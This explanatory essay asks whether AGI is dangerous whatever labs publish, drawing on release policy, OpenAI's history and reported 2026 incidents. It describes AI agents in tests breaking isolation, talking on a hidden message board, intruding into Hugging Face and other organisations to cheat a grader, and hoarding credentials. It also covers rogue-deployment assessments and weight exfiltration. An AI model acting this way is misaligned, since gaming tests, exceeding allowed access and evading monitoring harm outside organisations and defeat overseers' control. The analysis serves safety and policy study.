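# Whether AGI Is Dangerous Regardless of Whether Its Research Is Published

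## What can be published or withheld, and which dangers are at stake

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and researchers have argued for about a decade over whether those companies should publish what they learn. Some hold that AGI would be dangerous whether or not anyone published the research behind it. This claim has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that serious danger remains whatever a lab releases or withholds. The strong form is that the lab's choice does not change the danger, so its release policy (what it makes available, to whom and when) matters little.

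The weak form concerns the size of the danger and the strong form concerns whether publication changes it. Neither implies the other, so an argument for one may not support the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if labs keep their research secret and a 14% risk if they publish it. Almost anyone would call both risks serious, so the weak form is true. The strong form is false, because secrecy removes four percentage points of risk, more than a quarter of the total. If the figures were swapped, publishing would be safer and the weak form would still be true. If the risk were one in a million under either policy, the strong form would be true and the weak form false.

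*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, calls this difference "marginal risk" for models that anyone can download. Marginal risk is how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. The report warns that small additions from successive releases can build up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable at the time. So defending the strong form takes more than showing that any single release adds little risk.

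### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes paid work the measure. A survey of definitions by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, goes back to a 1997 text on international security, where AGI meant systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and could serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the well-educated adult as its standard. Its method is to give an AI system the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

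On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model and told reporters that it probably marked the onset of AGI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither of them named a definition or a test. Test results do not settle whether AGI has arrived. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI qualified as AGI years ago by some older definitions and still lacks essential faculties by others.

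The disagreement over what counts as AGI matters less to the publication question than one might expect, because the dangers come from particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or doing AI research. A system can have those abilities before people agree to call it AGI.

### The layers a lab can publish or withhold

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains some of the most capable models. When people ask whether such a lab "publishes", they may mean different things.

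| Layer | What outsiders gain | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a capability exists | Knowledge that the goal is reachable | The method, and everything below |
| Ideas: papers, methods, results | The method in outline | Working code, data, computing power |
| Code and training data | Much of the recipe | The computing power to train the model |
| Weights | The finished model, to run and alter | Hardware to run it on |
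| Hosted access | Use of the model on the lab's terms | The weights, and freedom from the lab's controls |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce answers. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and alter them. Bengio and colleagues point out that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training code and data. Releasing weights is irreversible, since a hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's machines. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. With hosted access, the lab runs the model on its own computers and answers requests, so it can watch for abuse, fix a flaw for every user at once, or shut the service down.

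Release can be partial. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) distinguishes six levels of access, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Some labs let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further for their own purposes) without giving them the weights. Whittlestone and Ovadya's *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) treats release as a choice of what to share, when, and with whom, and observes that researchers rarely take the most open option on all three, even when nobody is worried about safety.

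In *Clopen AI*, the AI researcher Krakovna (2016) thought papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working system from a paper. She proposed that a lab might publish the code for an AGI's goal, so that the public could check it, and withhold the code that pursues the goal. This would suit a system whose goal is written in readable code better than it suits today's language models, because much of what these models do comes from training on data.

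Even the top row of the table, the knowledge that a technology is feasible, has value. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Bostrom remarks that a firm can profit from being the first to know this, even if others find out soon after. Labs usually reveal it without much thought when they announce a model.

Withholding means keeping a finding or a model from people outside the lab, entirely or for a time. The lab still has what it withholds, and it can use a finished model internally, including for AI research. A pause means stopping the training of more capable models, though the lab may go on selling those it has already trained.

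### Four dangers, and what publication changes

Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and that nobody can stop or correct. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, for instance by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. Concentration of power means that a small group gains lasting dominance by controlling advanced AI. The fourth danger is a careless race, in which labs skip precautions for fear that a rival will build AGI first. OpenAI worried in its Charter about a race late in AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions".

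Unlike the other dangers listed, the race does harm mostly by making the others more likely, especially loss of control. Bengio and colleagues don't give it its own category. They divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks. It is listed separately here because publication affects it separately. For example, a lab could publish work that doesn't help criminals but lets its competitors catch up.

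Publication affects these dangers indirectly, by changing who can build or run a capable system, when they can do it, how careful they are, and who can check them. Open weights let people run a finished model they could never have trained. Published ideas may lead to capable systems sooner, although Bostrom found even this less certain than it sounds. A single lab that opens up its basic research plausibly speeds up the field, but a rule forcing every lab to do so might slow it, because firms would earn less from their discoveries and could invest less in making them. How careful a lab is depends partly on how close its nearest rival is. How well outsiders can check a project depends on what they can see. Bostrom views openness about safety methods and goals more favorably than openness about source code, and would have outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

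A release can therefore increase one danger while reducing another. When a lab publishes its model's weights, it makes misuse easier but also makes it harder for any one company to keep the technology to itself. Someone who mainly fears misuse and someone who mainly fears monopoly may agree on every fact about the release and still disagree about whether it was wise.

### From founding openness to closed models

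OpenAI has held most of these positions over its history. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. It was then a non-profit and wanted AI to be distributed as widely and evenly as possible.

Within weeks or months, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company neared its goal. Fortune (2024) dates the email to 2016. Sutskever took the company's name to mean only that all people would share in the benefits of AI once it existed, and he thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk, a co-founder, answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk had sued the company for abandoning its mission.

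The programmer Willison (2024) reproduced a longer text of the email, which includes Sutskever's reasoning. If AI improves very suddenly at some point (a "hard takeoff") and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous group with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. Sutskever still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it would help recruitment. Bostrom's analysis supports the point about recruitment, because able researchers prefer employers who let them make their names by publishing. The email contradicts the strong form of the claim, since Sutskever thought that AGI was dangerous and that publication would make it more so.

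OpenAI wrote in its public 2018 Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This distinguishes capability findings, which mainly make AI more able, from safety findings, which mainly make it easier to control or understand.

The first test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It acknowledged that some researchers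 could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter.

OpenAI then began a staged release of GPT-2, publishing the 124-million-parameter version in February, a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version in August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts that students at two universities replicated GPT-2 in the meantime. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, talked to other researchers and decided not to publish his version. A group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that the model could be replicated.

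OpenAI used the nine months to look for harm. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a Cornell survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI also monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse, but no strong evidence that it had occurred. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that this method would miss governments and skilled criminal groups.

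Seven years later, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), called the fear about GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry". That is probably right, but it makes the episode poor evidence on whether withholding works, since keeping back a model that could do little harm could not have prevented much. The replications are better evidence. They show that withholding gives little protection once a lab has described its method and the model is cheap to train. But leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which no group of students can pay.

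Altman credits GPT-2 with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing each level of capability so that society can adjust before the next. In practice, OpenAI gave people access to its models but kept the weights, and after GPT-2 it published no open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Other large companies also closed off their most powerful systems, a trend Solaiman described in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* in 2023. Stability AI started with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

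### Who holds which view

Whittlestone and Ovadya trace the disagreement to different beliefs about how bad the risks of openness and of secrecy are, whether restricting release achieves anything, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. The strong form is mainly a belief that restricting release achieves nothing, usually on the ground that somebody else will build the system and release it anyway. Some machine-learning researchers argued this about GPT-2, including Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way of creating hype. Supporters of a pause tend to hold the weak form, because a lab that withholds a model has still trained it. Many of them would also welcome secrecy about capability findings.

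The view that publishing less lowers the danger is most common at frontier labs that keep their model weights closed and among researchers who worry about misuse. Secrecy also protects the labs' products, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a lab withheld something for safety or for commercial reasons.

Many academics and open-source developers think that secrecy raises the danger, as do some governments whose countries have no frontier lab. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called responsible openness of models essential for India and the Global South. Companies such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published model weights, though not necessarily because they share this view.

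OpenAI's position is hard to classify. Altman argues that a handful of companies should not control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and he wants as many people as possible to have general AI. This is the classic argument against secrecy. But the company pursues that aim mostly through hosted access, which lets people use the model while OpenAI keeps the power to change it or switch it off.

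## Why an AI system can be dangerous before anyone outside the lab has it

People who think that AGI would be dangerous with or without publication usually have loss of control in mind. Misuse needs a user, so a lab can prevent some of it by refusing access. But an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions only has to be running, and it runs inside the lab before it runs anywhere else. The argument goes like this:

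1. Training may give an AI system goals or habits that nobody intended.
2. If the system is capable enough, it can act on them as soon as it runs, using whatever tools and network connections it has.
3. The lab runs the system before any release, in training, in tests and in its own work.
4. So withholding the system from the public does not remove the danger.

This conclusion is the weak form of the claim, that serious danger remains whatever the lab releases. The strong form also assumes that publishing has no effect on how many groups build such systems, how soon they build them, or how careful they are, and none of the four steps supports that assumption.

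### Two versions of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the most extreme version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped) builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, people will lose control of it and everyone will die. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes this as the default outcome in their view, or what happens unless someone finds a way to prevent it. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system's aims match people's, so in their view a careful lab would fail just as a reckless one would.

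If they are right, it doesn't matter who builds the system, but it still matters whether and when someone does, and published research could affect both. Their thesis also depends on "current techniques", which published safety research might change. So even this version does not establish the strong form of the claim. Their thesis is also about superintelligence, which goes well beyond AGI, so someone could reject it and still think that an unreleased AGI could do serious damage.

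In January 2025, most AI labs' safety policies concentrated on testing a model before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published that month, compares this with crash-testing cars or checking toys for choking hazards, which makes sense when the main risk is to the customer. METR thought powerful AI was more like dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where developers must take strong security measures long before they deploy anything.

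Outsiders may steal a model before its release, and employees may misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended. METR's examples are sabotaging AI research, copying its own weights to computers outside the company, and persuading or coercing people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training, and a lab that tests only at the end would miss it. METR still considered pre-release tests necessary because they can prevent much of the abuse by outsiders.

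METR also pointed out that training a model is harder to undo than using it. A lab can end public access or internal use, which ends the danger from that use. But once the weights exist, somebody can steal them even if nobody is running the model. METR therefore wanted labs to test models before using them widely inside the company, to secure their weights before training anything more powerful, and to tell the public how they make these decisions. It thought secrecy made matters worse because the public would bear a risk without knowing about it or consenting to it, though it granted that hiding a model's existence gives some protection against thieves.

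### How well the steps hold up

The first step has support from inside the labs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimization step an enormous number of times and get a system whose overall behavior they cannot fully explain. Pachocki's main worry is that a model's good behavior in training may not generalize to situations unlike any it met there. Later training can also undo good behavior learned earlier. If a lab rewards a well-behaved model for reaching very hard objectives, the model may learn to rationalize whatever achieves them.

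Critics doubt that this must end in disaster. A review in Lawfare calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* also rejects their argument, though it notes that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio take Yudkowsky's concerns seriously. The argument also has a logical gap, because a system could have motives no human would share and still accept correction.

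Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. The improvement counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty. It does little to weaken the first step of the argument, which is only that training *may* produce goals nobody intended.

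In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were willing to share. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies (running copies of a model that work through tasks with software tools) could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily and could have left without notice, so the assessment depended on their goodwill.

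A small rogue deployment is far from the overthrow of humanity, but the four steps require only serious harm.

Hardly anyone disputes the third step, since a lab cannot train or test a model without running it. Labs also use unreleased models for work, but it is unclear how closely people supervise them. Fortune (2026) reported company figures showing that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's research agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, but the agents finished many others without help. Staff handed over very little high-level research planning.

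Defenders of withholding can reasonably argue that a model is easier to control inside one lab than in use everywhere, because fewer copies run and the lab controls the computers and can switch them off. Open weights therefore add to the risk of losing control as well as the risk of misuse, since nobody can recall them. But a lab's internal network contains things that a customer's account does not, such as the model's own weights, very large computing clusters and the training runs for its successors. When testing a model, a lab may also switch off safeguards that customers cannot.

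### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to see how much they could do, and had tried to isolate them from the internet.

The activity in the Hugging Face incident came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Sol agents also reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset (OpenAI, 2026, *The Hugging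 Face incident and the road ahead*).

The trouble began in May, during training, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart started leaving messages for one another on an internal software service. Some agents also reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who later led the security response did not know how significant it was. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the service they were using. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

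The agents got into Hugging Face's systems over the following days. As Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, Hugging Face defended itself with the help of an open-weight model and announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. An alert there on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day the company connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack. It disclosed its role on July 21.

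By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Within OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets. They also got into four accounts on other online services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. METR and Redwood did not check the extent of the damage, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behavior.

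The agents did all this to cheat on a test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Most agents already had the answer they needed. But some had read that the grader might also check how they had found it, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy or deceive the grader. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents gained nothing. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Others declined, including one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

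OpenAI found that cheating of this kind had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then unintentionally reinforced it. This was still some distance from what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, since the agents were mostly trying to get a passing grade. But some came closer when they stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

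The incident shows that an AI system can harm an outside organization without being released. OpenAI was already withholding the model, so no decision about publishing it would have prevented the harm. The incident is weaker evidence that such a system could cause a catastrophe, because the agents had a hacking task and reduced safeguards, and Hugging Face contained the damage. People eventually stopped the agents, so this was not a full loss of control.

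It is debatable how much the reduced safeguards excuse what happened. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during this test, and found that the instructions and software surrounding the model in ChatGPT can reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. So a model can be more dangerous inside the lab than in a hosted product, because the lab applies many of its safeguards only to the product. Labs will keep running such tests because they need to know what a model can do without its safeguards. The agents also first got around their restrictions in training, so the July test cannot fully explain their behavior.

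Part of the failure was carelessness. OpenAI already used software to monitor the models' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. One of the independent investigators also called it a warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and warned that it might be the last. OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. It also paused part of the training of the models it did plan to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

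Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. In Congress, two representatives cited the attack when they proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would let the government order a large developer to slow or shut down its most powerful models, and would require the developer to have the technical means to comply. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only incidents that occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack came out of a structured test, so the reporting rule might not have covered it.

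### Similar incidents at other labs

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did not have to break out of anything to get it, because a mistake in the set-up, built by a contractor called Irregular, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

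Anthropic first described these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, after finding a fourth case from January and studying the earlier ones more closely, Anthropic took back part of this. It now thought the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the incident and gave it clearer signs that it was on the real internet, its behavior hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

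Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned task. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to pursue goals of their own, so this finding supports their critics. But a system can harm people just as badly by pursuing an assigned task and disregarding the damage.

In early August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The next day Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a set-up error by Irregular, which said that Anthropic had already disclosed the same error and that the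 model had not escaped from a sandbox. The cases at Anthropic and Meta are therefore better evidence of poor containment than of AI systems' ability to defeat good containment. The OpenAI incident is stronger evidence of that ability.

### Models that may never leave the lab

By November 2026, some people at the labs doubted that their best models should be released at all. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was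 also debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so it is hard to say how bad the problem is. Such models certainly exist, though. An unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician at Anthropic prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Keeping frontier models for internal use would stop customers from misusing them, but it would do much less about loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged this, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Internal-only use would also give the lab sole use of the most capable AI in existence, which increases the danger of concentrated power. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. A slower release gives a lab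 more time to find faults, but the lab may be using the model internally in the meantime.

Much of that work is AI research. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. A fault in one model could then affect the next, for example if the model did poor safety research and nobody noticed. Pachocki also reports that reading a model's written reasoning, OpenAI's main way of catching such faults, is becoming less reliable. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

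### How publication could still affect this danger

Withholding a model does not make it safe inside the lab, but publication could increase the number of labs that run such models. Suppose, with invented figures, that each lab has a 2% chance per year of a serious accident and that the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then about 6% with three labs and about 18% with ten. If published methods or weights allowed seven more labs to run such models, that chance would roughly triple, even if nothing changed at the original three.

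The accidents would not be fully independent. Anthropic and Meta both got into trouble through the same contractor, and such shared causes make the total risk rise more slowly as labs join. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, though, the first superintelligence is enough to cause catastrophe, and the number of labs matters mainly because more labs may build it sooner. Secrecy might not keep the number of labs down for long either. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable hacking abilities soon.

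Labs that share capability findings may also speed up AI development, and more powerful systems may then arrive before anyone knows how to control them. But Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has generally been tied to progress in AI as a whole. Researchers could monitor written reasoning, for instance, only once models reasoned in writing. A lab that kept its capability findings secret might therefore slow down other people's safety work too.

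The effect on care is the easiest to observe, because the disclosures of 2026 show it. Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23 because OpenAI had gone public about Hugging Face two days earlier. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found all three break-ins it disclosed on July 30. The earliest dated from April, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

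Google had known since July that one of its models had broken into real companies' systems in three tests, but it disclosed this only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked (Willison, 2026). Google's reason for not disclosing it sooner was that the model had done no harm and had stopped once it determined that the systems were real. Anthropic's internal research model had also stopped by itself, but Anthropic still told the public about it.

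## How withheld AI capabilities reach other groups

Secrecy can limit how many groups have a dangerous capability only until the others find another model or method that gives them the same capability. They may discover it themselves, learn about it from a rival's employees, steal it, copy it from a product's outputs, or wait until someone else releases it. A lab's release policy affects some of these routes much more than others.

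### Independent discovery

Labs of similar strength can reach the same result at about the same time. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much computing time the logic problem 3-SAT requires. OpenAI released its proof on October 26. Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which reports that an internal model discovered the core algorithm on October 16.

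Anthropic's model therefore did not copy OpenAI's published proof, which came out ten days later. But the two discoveries were not fully independent. Both companies train similar models with similar methods on much of the same published mathematics. AI systems had also solved enough famous problems by then to make this one worth trying, and it is hard to rule out that rumors passed between the companies.

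This shared background hardly matters to the question of secrecy, because Anthropic would still have had a proof if OpenAI had kept its own to itself. We can infer less from this case about groups with weaker models, which might not have found a proof for a long time. But once a proof was public, researchers posted simpler ones within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. A theorem also spreads more easily than a training method, because nobody needs a data center to use it.

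Hacking ability is a second example. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

### Why it helps to know that something is possible

Much of the work of developing a new method is searching for it. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a month to test. A lab that tries them one after another will need five and a half months on average. If a rival's announcement narrows the choice to two, the average falls to a month and a half. In practice, the lab also can't be sure that any of the ten will work, and this doubt may have kept it from starting.

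Showing that a capability is possible can spur other groups to develop it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls this a "four minute mile" effect in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after Roger Bannister first did in 1954. ChatGPT had a similar effect in China, although OpenAI launched it in November 2022 without publishing the model's weights. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening at home and Chinese labs scrambled to build their own models.

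One example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. In mid-2023, Pachocki recalls, OpenAI saw the first results that convinced it the method would scale. It released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and hid its reasoning from users, partly to stop rivals from training on it. The following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the interval between the two releases at 130 days.

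So OpenAI had the idea to itself for more than a year before its announcement and for about four months afterwards. The comparison probably overstates how well silence worked, because OpenAI needed much of that year to turn early results into a finished model. Some rivals may also have been faster than DeepSeek. Epoch AI heard that Anthropic had rebuilt the method within about two weeks of the announcement. That report is hearsay, though such knowledge also spreads this way.

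Other groups can build a rough equivalent of an AI system with few details of how the original was made. When Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders learned the general design of the network but not its exact architecture or how the company had trained it. A small academic team still built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half as much computing power to train.

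AI may make this kind of reconstruction cheaper. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a fix to locate a flaw, much as researchers can use an announcement to tell which line of research is worth pursuing.

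### Staff, leaks and theft

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, whatever their lab's release policy. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and others have gone from OpenAI to smaller labs such as Mistral. A lab can limit what departing researchers know by telling fewer staff about each project, but that makes it harder for staff to help one another.

Poorer labs lose researchers to richer ones as well as gaining them, so movement between labs does not mainly favor those that are behind. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A richer lab can also learn from a poorer one's published work.

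Leaked weights give the recipient a finished model, not just an understanding of how to build one. The weights of both Stable Diffusion and Meta's LLaMA language model leaked. Meta offered LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. In both cases the developer had planned to share the weights with some outsiders, which made a leak more likely than for a model that never leaves the lab.

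Thieves don't need such an opening, as METR warned. Theft would also help a group with little computing power more than any other route would, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. It is hard to know how often theft happens, since a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet and the victim may not notice. AI agents can now steal too, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

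### Distillation

A lab can learn from a rival's model without ever seeing its weights. In distillation, it puts a large number of questions to the stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. (In the original sense of the word, the weaker model learns from the probability the stronger one gives to every possible output. Most people now use it for training on the answers alone.)

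A modest amount of data can transfer much of one model's ability to another if the receiving model is large enough. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

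Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this could amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its smaller models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes labs setting up thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around the company's restrictions. It gives two main reasons why Chinese labs have kept up: distillation, and access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centers.

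Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the US government to restrict them further, so it has an interest in this explanation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says of how Chinese labs keep pace that "it's really not a distillation story". Epoch AI takes a middle position. It guesses that distillation lets a lab approach a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but doubts that it can save a factor of ten. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers targeted and worse elsewhere. A lab that wants strong reasoning still has to let its model learn by trial and error.

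Distillation depends heavily on release policy. A rival can't collect answers from a model that only the lab's staff can use, and it can collect fewer if the lab admits only selected customers. Hosted access keeps the weights at the lab but still gives competitors answers to train on.

### Releases by rivals

When one lab withholds a capability, outsiders can sometimes wait for another developer to publish the weights of a model that has it, which makes the capability available to everyone. About five months after Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described an open-weight model that, like Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattacks by itself.

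Such releases depend on the decisions of a few companies, and those decisions change. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed one. Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek published R1. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. If more Chinese labs did the same, as Anthropic thinks they are starting to, the public would wait longer for each capability even if rival labs kept catching up just as fast.

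### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups have measured how long it takes before anyone can download a model as good as the leading closed ones. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months for the year so far.

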